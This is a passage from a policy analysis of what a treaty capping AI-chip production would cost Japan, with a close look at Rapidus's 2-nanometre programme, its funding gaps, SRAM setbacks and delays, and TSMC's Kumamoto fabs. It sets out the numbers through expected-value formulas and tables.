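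The state's possible loss grows each year. Its shares in Rapidus will have cost ¥250 billion by the end of 2026 and, under METI's purchase plan, ¥650 billion by the end of fiscal 2029. METI is also preparing a ¥550 billion guarantee through IPA, according to Global Times' *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), and the state would have to repay the guaranteed loans if Rapidus could not. The shares and guarantee would total ¥1.2 trillion, before counting new buildings. An early freeze would cost the Treasury less, but it would also give Rapidus the smallest allowance.

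State ownership could make a cap easier to accept in one respect, because the government would not have to compensate itself, though the 32 companies that invested ¥167.6 billion in February 2026 might demand compensation. If a freeze pushed Rapidus towards insolvency, the emergency clause would give the state enough votes to control most later decisions. It could keep the engineers together or switch the fab to permitted products. With its present shareholding, however, it would still fall slightly short of the two-thirds of votes needed for the biggest decisions.

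### The next node and the 2026 growth strategy

Rapidus plans to follow its 2-nanometre chips with a new generation every two or three years, starting with 1.4 nanometres and then 1 nanometre, and to pay for each one partly with earnings from the last. When Nikkei and Yomiuri reported in November 2025 that a second Hokkaido fab would make 1.4-nanometre chips from 2029, Rapidus called such reports speculation, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Eyes 2029 1.4nm Production with 2nd Hokkaido Fab* (2025). The approved plan includes the 1.4-nanometre generation, so the doubt is mainly about the factory and the date.

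If everyone kept to schedule, Rapidus would narrow its gap with TSMC from two years at 2 nanometres to about one year at 1.4 nanometres, which supports the argument that Japan can catch up. TSMC aims to make 1.4-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2028, and Samsung has moved its target to 2029. A freeze on output at the 2-nanometre stage would remove the earnings meant to help Rapidus pay for the move to 1.4 nanometres.

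Fujitsu is also considering having Rapidus use its newer 1.4-nanometre process to make a central processor for AI and scientific computing, with use planned for about 2029. Tom's Hardware connects the chip with a successor to Fugaku, Japan's best-known supercomputer. METI will also give Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to ¥76 billion to develop energy-saving AI chips that Rapidus would probably manufacture, according to GMT8 Press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026). These projects are the closest Japan has to a domestic supply chain for advanced AI chips, with public money supporting both the designer and the factory. A cap on AI accelerators would probably cover the energy-saving chips, but whether it covered Fujitsu's central processor would depend on how accelerators were defined.

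Sanae Takaichi's government has made this part of its general economic policy. Its growth strategy, *日本成長戦略* (2026), published on 21 July, lists AI and semiconductors first among 17 strategic fields. The government expects public and private investment in these fields to exceed ¥370 trillion by fiscal 2040, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 370 T. Yen in Strategic Investments by FY 2040* (2026). That would be about ¥25 trillion a year over 15 years, most of it unrelated to Rapidus. The government also plans to concentrate investment in the five years from fiscal 2027, so a cap agreed soon would come just as spending was due to increase.

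The Cabinet Secretariat's *Outline of the Japan's Growth Strategy* (2026) divides the programme into investment in crisis resilience and investment in growth. Minister Akazawa has put Rapidus under both headings, calling it the core of "crisis management investment" in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025) and the core of growth investment three months later. The difference would matter in a negotiation because other countries could pay Japan for lost growth, perhaps by buying its production allowance, but money would be of little use to a carmaker that could not get chips during a blockade.

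In a February 2026 reply in the Diet, reproduced by METI, Prime Minister Takaichi also promised to expand investment in AI and semiconductors together so that each would support the other. A production cap would interfere with both parts of this plan, because Japanese AI developers could buy fewer accelerators and Japanese fabs could make fewer.

### Does a fab in Hokkaido make Japan safer?

Rapidus will depend on other countries even if it succeeds. Its lithography machines come from ASML and its process technology from IBM, while most AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. Eiki Tagami, a researcher at a Tokyo think tank, writes in *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* (Institute of Geoeconomics, 2026) that fabs in Kumamoto and Hiroshima still send their wafers abroad for the later stages of production. Japan therefore lacks a complete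 domestic supply chain for advanced chips.

Supporters reply that they never aimed for self-sufficiency. According to Nishikawa, officials recognised in 2021 that Japan could not develop the technology alone and sought partners abroad from the beginning. Higashi expects companies in friendly countries to share the work, with Japanese toolmakers and materials firms contributing a good deal. Rapidus plans to start advanced packaging in volume in Hokkaido in the first half of fiscal 2028, which would fill part of the gap Tagami describes. METI's advisory council also checked that the company's technology licences would continue and that it would stockpile critical materials nearby and find more than one supplier. The council was satisfied, on assumptions it did not spell out, that Rapidus could cope with changes in foreign governments' policies.

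This reply is reasonable for machines. A war over Taiwan would stop TSMC's fabs there at once, but ASML could still ship from the Netherlands, and machines already in Hokkaido would keep working while spare parts lasted. Memory is a bigger problem because two of the three HBM suppliers are Korean, and JEITA includes the Korean peninsula among the places where an emergency might begin. In such a crisis, Rapidus might make processors for cars and still have no HBM for AI accelerators.

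A Hokkaido fab would also be a poor emergency replacement for TSMC, because adapting a design to another company's process takes many months for leading-edge chips. Rapidus could protect only customers who had prepared a design for its process before the crisis. According to Global Times, its general-purpose chips for cars and robots are now due first, in the second half of fiscal 2027, and its chips for AI data centres are due in fiscal 2028 or later. But Tagami notes that few Japanese products use 2-nanometre chips.

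Recent shortages have mostly involved older chips. In autumn 2025 China stopped exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker under Chinese ownership, after the Dutch government intervened in its management. European and Japanese carmakers feared production cuts. *日本の先端半導体の現在地* (2026), an article in Asahi Kasei's *ARC Watching*, explains that carmakers cannot quickly replace a chip they have tested for use in cars. The episode is good evidence that Japan is vulnerable to a cutoff, but a 2-nanometre fab would not have helped, because Nexperia sells simple, cheap parts.

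Supporters are relying on future demand. Nishikawa expects generative AI to need many more advanced chips and thinks electricity costs will favour chips with finer circuits. A small fab could also meet some buyers' needs. In the 2023 interview, Nishikawa estimated that a company such as Toyota or Volkswagen would need at most a few hundred thousand state-of-the-art chips for its high-end self-driving vehicles. If the company needed 300,000 and Rapidus got 30 good chips from each wafer, as assumed earlier, the order would take 10,000 wafers, or less than two months of production at the planned starting rate of 6,000 a month. Car chips are likely to be smaller than AI accelerators, so the order could take fewer wafers.

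This suggests that Japan could get much of the security it wants from far less capacity than Rapidus needs to make a profit. If Tokyo mainly wanted to protect its carmakers against chip shortages, it might accept a low cap and cover the fab's losses, but it would still have to reject a cap of zero.

A more ambitious version of the security argument draws on the growth strategy's phrase "autonomy and indispensability", where indispensability means making something that other countries cannot easily do without. Tagami considers indispensability the real goal of Japan's chip policy. A report from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute likewise describes support for projects such as Rapidus as a way to gain international leadership and a say in the rules. On this view, Tokyo should get the fab working first and negotiate about caps afterwards, when it would have more to offer. But one late entrant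 is unlikely to become indispensable soon, and Japan already has a stronger position elsewhere. Nishikawa's own example is the silicon wafers that other countries' advanced chips depend on.

The security case is a strong reason to refuse a freeze on all leading-edge output, but a much weaker reason to refuse a cap on AI accelerators alone, because Rapidus could still make chips for cars, robots and defence. Officials who regard domestic AI computing as a security need in itself would object to both.

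### Is the money already spent a reason to refuse?

The ¥2.6 trillion that the state has committed does not, by itself, justify refusing a cap. Most of it is gone or promised whatever Tokyo decides. Let V be the value to Japan of a working Rapidus, including the security it provides, p the chance that it will work, and F the further public money it needs. Leaving aside any benefit from the cap itself, carrying on is worthwhile if

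$$pV > F.$$

The comparison excludes past spending. Under METI's current plans, F includes about ¥300 billion for research and ¥400 billion for shares, plus the ¥550 billion guarantee if the company fails. If the chance of success is one in three, the expected loss on the guarantee is about ¥370 billion, so F is roughly ¥1.07 trillion and V would have to exceed ¥3.2 trillion. If the chance is one in two, V would have to exceed about ¥2 trillion. These thresholds are probably too low, because they leave out the new buildings and most of the cost of the 1.4-nanometre generation.

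Past spending does matter indirectly, because it has paid for a fab and trained engineers, which reduces the cost of finishing. A cap now would save Japan only the remaining cost, whereas one in 2022 would have saved nearly all of it, and each further year of investment makes finishing look cheaper compared with stopping. Tokyo could therefore become less willing to accept a freeze as Rapidus gets closer to production, even if nobody in government falls for the sunk-cost fallacy.

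The political obstacle is larger than the financial one. Akazawa said in June 2026 that the government must ensure Rapidus's success "for the sake of national interest". Any minister who later signed a freeze would have to explain what had changed. Hokkaido would lose jobs, and companies that invested at the government's urging would be angry.

On paper, though, METI has several opportunities to stop funding Rapidus. It has released research money in stages from the start. For the first ¥70 billion, Rapidus had to secure a licence for the process at a reasonable price, obtain help from imec and ASML, and produce a concrete plan for a pilot line. The advisory council wants a progress report at least every three months, and it told the government to reconsider whether to continue if serious problems arise and do not improve. Each new share purchase or guarantee needs money approved by the Diet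 and a fresh check that the support is still necessary. These rules do not oblige Tokyo to keep paying Rapidus if it decides that a treaty is worth more. If the company were already in trouble, a cap could even help ministers close the project without having to say that it had failed.

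## The view that Japan would give up little: Rapidus's technical and commercial record

Some analysts doubt that Rapidus will ever make 2-nanometre chips reliably or find enough buyers for them. If they are right, Japan would give up far less under a production cap than its ministers have suggested in speeches, because the industry the cap prevented would not have developed anyway.

Satoru Oyama, a semiconductor analyst who runs the consultancy Grossberg, told Nikkei in December 2026 that delays mattered less than whether Rapidus could reach volume production with yields that satisfy customers, according to Global Times. Kazuyoshi Saito of IwaiCosmo Securities points to the difficulty of running a fab continuously, with steady yields and at a viable cost. Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital thinks the main problem will be finding enough orders to fill the fab. Saito's and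 Chiou's remarks come from AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026), an automated news summary, so the wording may not be exact.

All three were discussing Rapidus, not a cap. Their doubts suggest that Tokyo would accept one only if they are right about the company and the government agrees with them. There is a good deal of evidence that they are right, but very little that the government agrees.

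### From the pilot line to the first design kit

Rapidus met its early public milestones. It broke ground at Chitose in September 2023, and in April 2025 it started its pilot line and exposed its first wafer with EUV light. By July it had made 2-nanometre transistors that, according to Tom's Hardware, behaved electrically as expected. That was quick, even for engineers who had practised the process in Albany. But Koike, the company's president, did not disclose how many working chips the wafers had yielded when he presented the prototype on 18 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025).

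Koike also said that Rapidus aimed to be ready to help customers with their designs by March 2026. The company gave a preliminary PDK to a few early customers in the first quarter of 2026, and in April Rapidus (2026) announced that it had met its goals for the fiscal year. It promised a general release of the kit by March 2027. For packaging, it had made a prototype interposer, which is the layer of wiring that joins several chips, such as a processor and its HBM. It made the prototype on a square panel 600 millimetres across, which has about five times the area of a standard wafer, so Rapidus could make more interposers at once.

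By then, Rapidus had begun to scale back its US research early because of funding constraints and schedule pressure, according to Chiang's *Rapidus scales back US 2nm R&D early, raising timeline and funding concerns*. Koike nevertheless said in August 2026 that volume production was on schedule, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Rapidus's 2nm Speed Strategy* (2026).

### The missing memory cells

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had still not made a working SRAM cell. SRAM (static random-access memory) is the small, fast memory inside a processor. It holds the data and instructions the processor is about to use, so the processor reads less often from slower memory outside the chip. An advanced processor may have hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, according to 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report.

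Each cell stores one bit, a 0 or a 1, usually with six transistors. Four form a loop of two switches that hold each other in position, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. The loop has to be strong enough to keep its value while the processor reads it, yet weak enough for the processor to overwrite it. The cell can do both only if its transistors are closely matched, a requirement that doesn't apply to a transistor tested alone. At 2 nanometres, a tiny variation in the transistors' dimensions can make the cell lose its data or fail to store new data.

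The number of cells makes the test much harder still. If each cell fails independently with probability f, the chance that a chip with M cells has no faulty ones is

$$P = (1-f)^M \approx e^{-Mf}.$$

For a chip with 300 million cells, half the chips will be free of faults only if no more than about one cell in 430 million fails. Designers relax this requirement by adding spare cells. If the spares could replace 100 faulty cells on each chip, a failure rate of about one in 3 million would be enough, which is still far stricter than a transistor test requires. If 99.9% of a fab's transistors worked, which would look excellent in a prototype, about 0.6% of six-transistor cells would fail, leaving roughly 1.8 million dead cells on the chip.

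SRAM also helps engineers diagnose defects. Every cell has an address, so when one fails they can look for the cause at that exact spot on the wafer. Until Rapidus has a working SRAM array, it will lack one of the best tools for improving its yield.

Rapidus needed stable SRAM production by the summer of 2026 to make 2-nanometre chips on time, and missing that date put it at least several months behind, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). The article also reports problems with dust and stray particles in the clean room. A single particle can ruin a circuit at this scale, so the two problems may be connected.

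Rapidus replied that it was still working to start volume production in the second half of fiscal 2027. It refused to discuss the details of its research, which were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). It pointed out that a panel of outside experts, commissioned by a government agency, had found in September that development was making progress. Rapidus's chairman, Higashi, had said in October that the project was on course, but gave no details.

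Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Rapidus could settle the matter by publishing test results. A later Nikkei report, as described by Global Times, gives the claim some support. It found that improvements to the memory cells were clearly lagging and that Rapidus also had trouble with the techniques it needs for stable volume production. That is a milder finding than having no working cells, and Nikkei may have spoken to some of the same people. Still, both reports are unlikely to be wrong about where the difficulty lies.

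### Why the AI chips will come later

On 3 December 2026 Rapidus itself confirmed part of the delay. It will still start making standard chips by March 2028, but AI data-centre chips will have to wait until the fiscal year ending in March 2029 or later, according to ifeng's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

Rapidus blames rising technical demands. A spokesperson said that AI was advancing at an astonishing speed and that the fabless companies it hopes to supply kept raising their requirements. This is a plausible partial explanation. A PDK has to predict how fast a circuit will run and how much power it will use, and designers of AI accelerators push both close to the limit. A small error in the kit might not matter for a robot's controller, but it could make an accelerator too slow or too hot to sell. The high-performance kit also describes more complicated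 circuits, so each change to it takes longer.

The memory problem may be another cause. AI accelerators tend to need a lot of SRAM, and Rapidus cannot give their designers reliable figures for SRAM cells it cannot yet make well. Standard chips would be affected too, but a simpler processor with less memory can tolerate a poorer cell. This is an inference, because Rapidus has not publicly linked the two delays.

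The new dates leave little room for further delays. Faisal reports that the standard kit should be ready as early as the start of 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028. Customers then have to finish a design, have test chips made and correct any mistakes before they order in volume, which often takes more than a year for an advanced processor. Companies with the preliminary kit can begin earlier, but a company that waited for the finished high-performance kit would have difficulty getting chips before the end of fiscal 2028.

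Rapidus will probably make only limited quantities of standard chips in fiscal 2027, because most large orders are likely to be for AI chips. It could therefore start production on its official date with most of the fab idle. "Volume production" is loosely defined, so the company and its critics might both claim to have been right.

### Sixty prospects and no volume order

By February 2026 Rapidus had given preliminary prices to about ten of the more than 60 companies in talks with it. Most of these companies work in high-performance computing, AI or edge computing (running software on a device instead of in a data centre), according to TrendForce's *Rapidus 2025 Financials Unveiled* (2026). None had placed a committed volume order by July, when Tom's Hardware reviewed Rapidus's plans, and the news coverage of the December delay does not mention one.

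Rapidus has been in talks with many companies for some time. In April 2025 Nikkei named Apple and Google among those companies, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*. Koike said then that tension between the United States and China was leading people to ask for another supplier. A large chip buyer has good reason to talk to Rapidus even if it never intends to order, since an alternative might help it bargain with TSMC.

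The two signed design partnerships are weaker commitments than orders. Tenstorrent agreed in 2023 to develop an accelerator with Rapidus, but as part of a publicly funded research project. Qualcomm is now considering buying Tenstorrent. The agreement with Esperanto is a memorandum of cooperation. Rapidus also has 17 chip design partners, including Synopsys and Infosys, according to AiSeek. They can help customers prepare a chip for the Hokkaido process, but they aren't buyers.

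At 25,000 wafer starts a month, Rapidus's fab would process 300,000 wafers a year. If each order used 10,000 wafers, like the carmaker's in the earlier example, Rapidus would need 30 orders a year to fill the fab. That would mean winning orders from half the companies now talking to it, or more if the chips were small. A single order from a company like Nvidia or Apple could also fill the fab. Chiou's doubt about filling it is therefore reasonable even if the process works perfectly.

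Rapidus hopes to charge more for faster production, which AsiaAI.FYI calls "Shinkansen pricing", after the bullet train. Start-ups that want a prototype quickly might well pay the higher price, but they seem unlikely to fill 300,000 wafers a year, and companies that need millions of chips usually care a good deal about the cost of each one.

Tom's Hardware also reports that Rapidus's chips could cost about ten times as much as Japan's current mainstream parts. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because most Japanese logic chips use processes more than a decade old, and any 2-nanometre chip would cost far more than those. The price relative to TSMC's 2-nanometre process matters more, but Rapidus has not made it public.

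### The missing trillions

Rapidus needs roughly ¥5 trillion to reach stable 2-nanometre production, according to figures that Tom's Hardware attributes to TrendForce and Nikkei. The company's approved plan puts the cost of the 2-nanometre generation at just over ¥4 trillion. The difference is about as large as the total Rapidus hopes to raise from private shareholders.

The table compares both estimates with the funding identified so far. It uses the maximum amount for research support, and the capital includes ¥7.3 billion from the eight founding companies.

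| Money counted | Running total (¥ trillion) | Short of ¥5 trillion by | Short of ¥4 trillion by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research support to fiscal 2026 and all capital raised so far | 2.78 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Plus research support and share purchases that METI plans but the Diet has not approved | 3.48 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Plus ¥550 billion in loans that the state would guarantee | 4.03 | 1.0 | about 0 |

The Japanese government could come close to paying for the 2-nanometre generation without more money from private shareholders if the lower estimate is right, but Rapidus would still be ¥1 trillion short if the higher one is. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, also thinks committed funding falls short of ¥5 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware. A further delay would raise the cost, because Rapidus has to pay its engineers and maintain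 its machines whether or not it sells chips.

Private investors seem cautious. The 32 companies in the February 2026 funding round invested an average of about ¥5 billion each, which is little for a company the size of Toyota or Sony. Some are potential customers, and a small stake is a cheap way to maintain ties with a possible supplier. TrendForce, citing Nikkei xTECH, reported that Rapidus had largely secured the private money it needed to start production in 2027, but that many investors were waiting to see what happened. A missed memory milestone is unlikely to make them more confident.

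Rapidus's prospects are hard to judge from its accounts. It lost only ¥375 million on sales of ¥147.4 billion in fiscal 2025, but those sales were essentially government payments for research, and the company does not yet know what customers will pay for its wafers.

### The distance to TSMC and Samsung

Rapidus was already about two years behind TSMC and Samsung at 2 nanometres. TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips steadily for Apple since the summer of 2026. For standard chips, Rapidus can still keep the gap to roughly two years. For AI data-centre chips, the gap has grown to between two and a half years and well over three, depending on when in fiscal 2028 production begins, if it begins that year.

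By late 2028 TSMC intends to be making 1.4-nanometre chips. A designer who wants the fastest possible accelerator might therefore have to choose between the first AI chips from Rapidus's new factory and a newer process from TSMC, the market leader. Some buyers would choose Rapidus because TSMC had no capacity left or because they wanted a supplier outside Taiwan, but they would probably be accepting a slower chip.

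Rapidus's chief technology officer, Kazunari Ishimaru, aims to narrow the company's lag behind TSMC to about six months by the 1-nanometre generation, according to TrendForce. To do that, Rapidus would have to develop three generations in less time than TSMC, which has far more money, engineers and wafers to learn from. So far the gap has widened, at least for AI chips.

### Elpida and Japan Display

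Japan has tried to rescue or create national champions in electronics, and two of the best-known attempts ended badly. One was Elpida, a memory maker that received ¥30 billion from the state-owned Development Bank of Japan in 2009 but still went bankrupt in February 2012, with debts of about ¥448 billion. It had competitive technology and large customers, but memory prices had collapsed and the yen was strong.

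Japan Display began in 2012, when a state-backed fund called INCJ invested ¥200 billion to merge the small-screen businesses of Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi. It came to depend on Apple for more than half of its sales and was late to make OLED screens, which Apple increasingly wanted for the iPhone. The company lost money year after year and INCJ rescued it more than once. INCJ had lost roughly ¥150 billion by the time it sold its last shares in 2025.

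Elpida and Japan Display both failed commercially even though they had working products. Rapidus has to solve the technical problem first and then face the same commercial risks. The comparison is limited, though, because the two older companies inherited ageing factories and sold products whose prices were falling, whereas Rapidus is new and wants to enter a market with too little supply. INCJ also bought most of Renesas, a chipmaker then in serious trouble, in 2013 and later sold its shares at a large profit. Three cases are too few to give a useful failure rate.

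Elpida and Japan Display are more helpful as evidence of how the government behaves when a project goes wrong. Elpida did not reach an agreement with METI and its banks on further support, and the government let it fail in 2012. The state kept funding Japan Display for years. Anyone who expects ministers to welcome a cap as a way out of Rapidus has to explain why they would treat it like Elpida rather than Japan Display. Rapidus is much more prominent than either company, and Akazawa, the industry minister, said in October 2026 that the government was ready to support it until it could fund itself.

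Elpida's bankruptcy also did not close its Hiroshima plant, which Micron still runs. If Rapidus failed, a foreign chipmaker might likewise buy the Hokkaido fab, which under a production cap would be more attractive if it came with an allowance. The allowance would then still have value to Japan, because the factory would still be in the country.

### Reasons to expect a recovery

Supporters can fairly reply that trouble is normal at a new node. Despite decades of experience, Intel planned to make 10-nanometre chips in volume by about 2016 and managed it only in 2019. According to Global Times, TSMC introduces a process in stages, starting with technically easier products. Rapidus's new plan is closer to this usual practice, and its original plan to launch both kinds of chip at the same time was perhaps the odd one. Even the people who told Bloomberg about the missing SRAM thought that Rapidus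 might eventually succeed, though several years late.

The comparison with Intel is less encouraging about Rapidus's finances. Intel could sell 14-nanometre chips while it fixed its next process, but Rapidus has no older product to sell, so the state would have to fund it through a delay of similar length. The outcome therefore depends on the Diet's willingness to keep funding Rapidus as well as on the engineers.

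Rapidus also has a technical reason to hope for faster progress. In an ordinary fab, wafers travel in lots, often of 25, and some machines clean or heat many wafers together. A wafer may have to wait until there are enough others to fill the machine. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time throughout the first stage of production, measure each one, and use AI models to look for patterns in the data. Engineers could then change a setting from one wafer to the next and see the effect sooner.

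Faster processing helps because a team can repeat the cycle more often. If the team has to see the finished result before making its next change, it gets three attempts a year when a wafer takes four months to pass through the fab, and six when it takes two. But processing wafers singly means the fab needs more machines for the same output, because a machine that could clean 50 wafers together now handles one. TSMC also learns from far more wafers than Rapidus can process, which may outweigh the benefit of a shorter cycle.

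There is little public evidence that the method works. The pilot line had been running for more than a year when Rapidus missed its memory milestone, although the company might have been further behind with ordinary methods. A published yield figure would be the best test. The September expert review offers limited reassurance, because Akazawa still cited it in November as proof that production plans were going smoothly, and Rapidus announced the delay less than a month later.

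The evidence suggests that Rapidus will probably make some 2-nanometre chips, late and in small numbers, but is much less likely to build a profitable AI chip business. Making those chips would give Japan some of the security it wants, so Japan could lose something by accepting a cap even if the sceptics are right about the profits.

### What weak prospects do to Japan's bargaining position

The cost of a cap to Japan falls quickly as Rapidus's chances get worse. In the earlier symbols, the expected loss from a cap that ended the project is the value of a working Rapidus, weighted by its chance of success, minus the public money still needed:

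$$L = pV - F.$$

For illustration, let V be ¥5 trillion, with F calculated from METI's plans as before.

| Chance that Rapidus works | Further public money (¥ trillion) | Expected loss from the cap (¥ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 3 | 1.07 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 5 | 1.14 | −0.1 (a small saving) |

If the chance of success fell from one in two to one in three, the loss would shrink by more than half, and at one in five the cap would save money. These results depend heavily on V, which nobody can measure. An official who believed that a domestic fab was worth ¥15 trillion in a Taiwan crisis would see a loss of almost ¥2 trillion even at one in five.

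Japan's response to a cap would also depend on its government's own estimate of what the country would give up, and the government shows little sign of sharing the sceptics' view. METI receives regular progress reports from Rapidus and knows more about the memory cells than any outside analyst, yet it is preparing to increase its investment. Officials may have seen encouraging results, or they may find it hard to admit doubts about a project they helped to start. In either case, a foreign negotiator would probably not persuade them that they had nothing to lose.

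Rapidus's difficulties would hurt Japan in a negotiation over shares. If governments based a limit on past output of AI accelerators, Rapidus would have no output to count before April 2028, and perhaps none before 2029. A rule based on a full year's production could leave it without a normal allowance until 2030. Each delay gives other countries more time to agree a limit that gives Japan no share. Japan would then have to base its case on planned production, and the December announcement makes those plans less convincing.

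Japan and the other parties may disagree about Rapidus's chances, which could make a bargain possible. A government that expects Rapidus to fail should expect to concede little by reserving an allowance for Japan, since most of it would go unused, while a Japanese government that expects success would value the allowance highly. For example, if the reserve covered 9 million accelerator dies a year and a foreign government gave Rapidus a one-in-five chance of using it, that government would expect an average of 1.8 million extra dies a year.

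A deal would be harder to reach if Japan could sell its allowance. Another producer would make the chips whether or not Rapidus succeeded, so governments that wanted a tight cap would have to plan for all 9 million chips. They would probably prefer a reserve that only a factory in Japan could use. Japan could still enter the industry under that arrangement, but it would have nothing to sell if the Hokkaido fab never worked.

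## What a cap would cost Japan beyond Rapidus: Kumamoto, memory, equipment and materials

An allowance reserved for factories in Japan could go to companies other than Rapidus. TSMC is building a fab in Kumamoto that is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in December 2028, and Micron is expanding its memory plant in Hiroshima to produce more HBM. Japanese companies also supply roughly 30% of the world's chipmaking equipment and half of its chipmaking materials, largely to factories abroad. Most of these businesses already have customers, so a cap could take away existing sales as well as those Japan hopes for.

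The state also has a direct interest in the factories. The table lists the maximum METI had agreed to pay towards each project by February 2026, along with the Kumamoto production plans it approved in October.

| Project | Maximum subsidy (¥ billion) | Planned wafers per month | First output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | 476 | 45,000 at 22–28 nm | December 2024 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | 732 (agreed for an older plan) | 6,000 at 3 nm in the first phase | December 2028 |
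| Micron Hiroshima, 2022 plan | 46.5 | 40,000 | Mid-2023 |
| Micron Hiroshima, 2023 plan | 167 | 40,000 | Winter 2025–26 |
| Micron Hiroshima, 2025 plan | 500 | 40,000 | Mid-2028 |

These ceilings add up to about ¥1.9 trillion, compared with the ¥2.6 trillion committed to Rapidus. Micron's three plans cover successive generations of memory at one site, so their wafer figures may overlap. Every company in the table promised to keep producing for at least ten years. If Tokyo signed a treaty that stopped their production, it would have to release them from that promise.

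### TSMC's two fabs in Kumamoto

TSMC owns about 86.5% of the Kumamoto company, JASM. Sony's chip subsidiary has 6%, Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%, according to TSMC's *JASM Set to Expand in Kumamoto Japan*. The first fab mainly supplies carmakers and industrial firms, and its processes are older than those used to make chips for training large AI models. It was meant to make 55,000 wafers a month at 12 to 28 nanometres, but it will give up the 12- and 16-nanometre processes and make 45,000 a month at 22 and 28, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026).

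TSMC has changed its plans for the second fab more than once. When METI approved the project in February 2024, the company planned to make 48,000 wafers a month at 6 and 12 nanometres and to ship the first chips by the end of 2027. Construction started in October 2025, after repeated delays, and soon stopped. Contractors had removed most of the heavy machinery from the site by early December, according to Fukuoka Now's *TSMC Halts Work for 4-nm Shift*. TSMC was then considering making 4-nanometre chips there instead, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Weighs Shifting Kumamoto 2nd Plant from 6nm/7nm to 4nm* (2025).

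In February 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told Prime Minister Takaichi that the fab would make 3-nanometre chips instead. The company attributed the change to "strong demand driven by AI" in a statement reproduced in Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy* (2026). Takaichi called the news "thrilling" and offered financial support, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to make advanced 3nm chips in Japan* (2026). She would find it hard to sign a freeze that left the fab empty.

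METI approved the new plan on 16 October 2026. It covers 6,000 wafers a month, an eighth of the old figure, and the ministry attributes the reduction to the more advanced product. Taiwan's economy ministry had approved 15,000 a month in March, according to Tseng of Taiwan's Central News Agency. The two figures are probably compatible, because METI has approved only a first phase and TSMC wants to expand if Tokyo pays more. TSMC expects to install the machines in 2028, according to Reuters' *TSMC plans 3-nanometre chip production launch in Japan in 2028* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC* that a magnitude 7 earthquake in July 2026 caused only a brief interruption and that work on the site had resumed by the next day.

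The new plan requires far more equipment per wafer. The fab's cost has risen from $12.2 billion to about $17 billion, according to a Yomiuri report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026). If that pays for 15,000 wafers a month, each wafer of monthly capacity costs about $1.1 million, compared with $254,000 under the 2024 plan. The change therefore helps toolmakers and hurts companies that sell plain silicon wafers.

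### Which caps would affect Kumamoto

A cap restricted to AI accelerators or advanced processes would not affect the first fab. Only a freeze on all logic chips would, and none of the proposals discussed earlier includes one. A new Sony–TSMC venture to make image sensors in Kumamoto should be equally safe. Sony is investing ¥465 billion and TSMC ¥282 billion, with mass production planned for 2029, according to Fukuoka Now's *Sony and TSMC establish ¥747 billion Kumamoto sensor venture* (2026).

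The second fab is much more exposed. A cap on only the leading edge, currently 2 nanometres, would not cover it, but many of today's AI accelerators are made on TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes, so a treaty meant to limit AI would presumably cover those too. Under a freeze on output at the end of 2026, the fab's allowance would be zero, like that of Rapidus.

A freeze on capacity or a limit on new equipment would hurt Kumamoto more than Rapidus, because Rapidus could still run the machines on its pilot line, while TSMC will have no production machines in its second Kumamoto fab until 2028. A limit on accelerators alone would hurt Kumamoto much less. Unlike Rapidus, TSMC already has orders for 3-nanometre phone and computer processors, and it could move some of that work to Japan.

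Kumamoto could also make more AI chips than Rapidus from the same number of wafers. TSMC has produced 3-nanometre chips in volume since late 2022, so more of its dies should work, perhaps 70% compared with the 50% assumed for Rapidus. At that yield, with 60 dies on each wafer, 6,000 wafers a month would give about 3 million working accelerator dies a year, and 15,000 would give 7.6 million. The larger figure is close to the 9 million estimated for Rapidus at full size, and TSMC is much more likely to reach it.

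### Japan's chips or TSMC's?

Whether Kumamoto's output counted against a Japanese allowance would depend on how the treaty assigned output to countries. METI counts chips in two ways. Its figures for Japan's market share are based on which company sells the chips, so they would leave out TSMC's output. But its target of ¥15 trillion in sales by 2030 includes every company that produces chips in Japan, so Kumamoto's sales count towards it.

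If the treaty assigned output by location, the second fab's output would count as Japan's, and Japan would be a latecomer with no existing output to count. Rapidus and TSMC's fab would then compete for any reserve Tokyo obtained, and TSMC's would be the safer choice. If the treaty assigned output by ownership, Sony, Denso and Toyota's combined 13.5% stake would entitle Japan to about 2,000 of the 15,000 wafers a month.

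If each company had its own allowance, TSMC would have the largest in the world and could use it anywhere, but it probably wouldn't use it in Japan. Under a freeze, TSMC could make everything it was allowed to make in its existing fabs, mostly in Taiwan, without buying new machines, so Tokyo would have to pay it to move production to Kumamoto. Taiwan's government might also object, since TSMC needed its approval for the Kumamoto project.

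Counting AI chip production by company or factory rather than by country might be easier politically, because China would hardly accept a treaty that listed Taiwan as a country with its own share.

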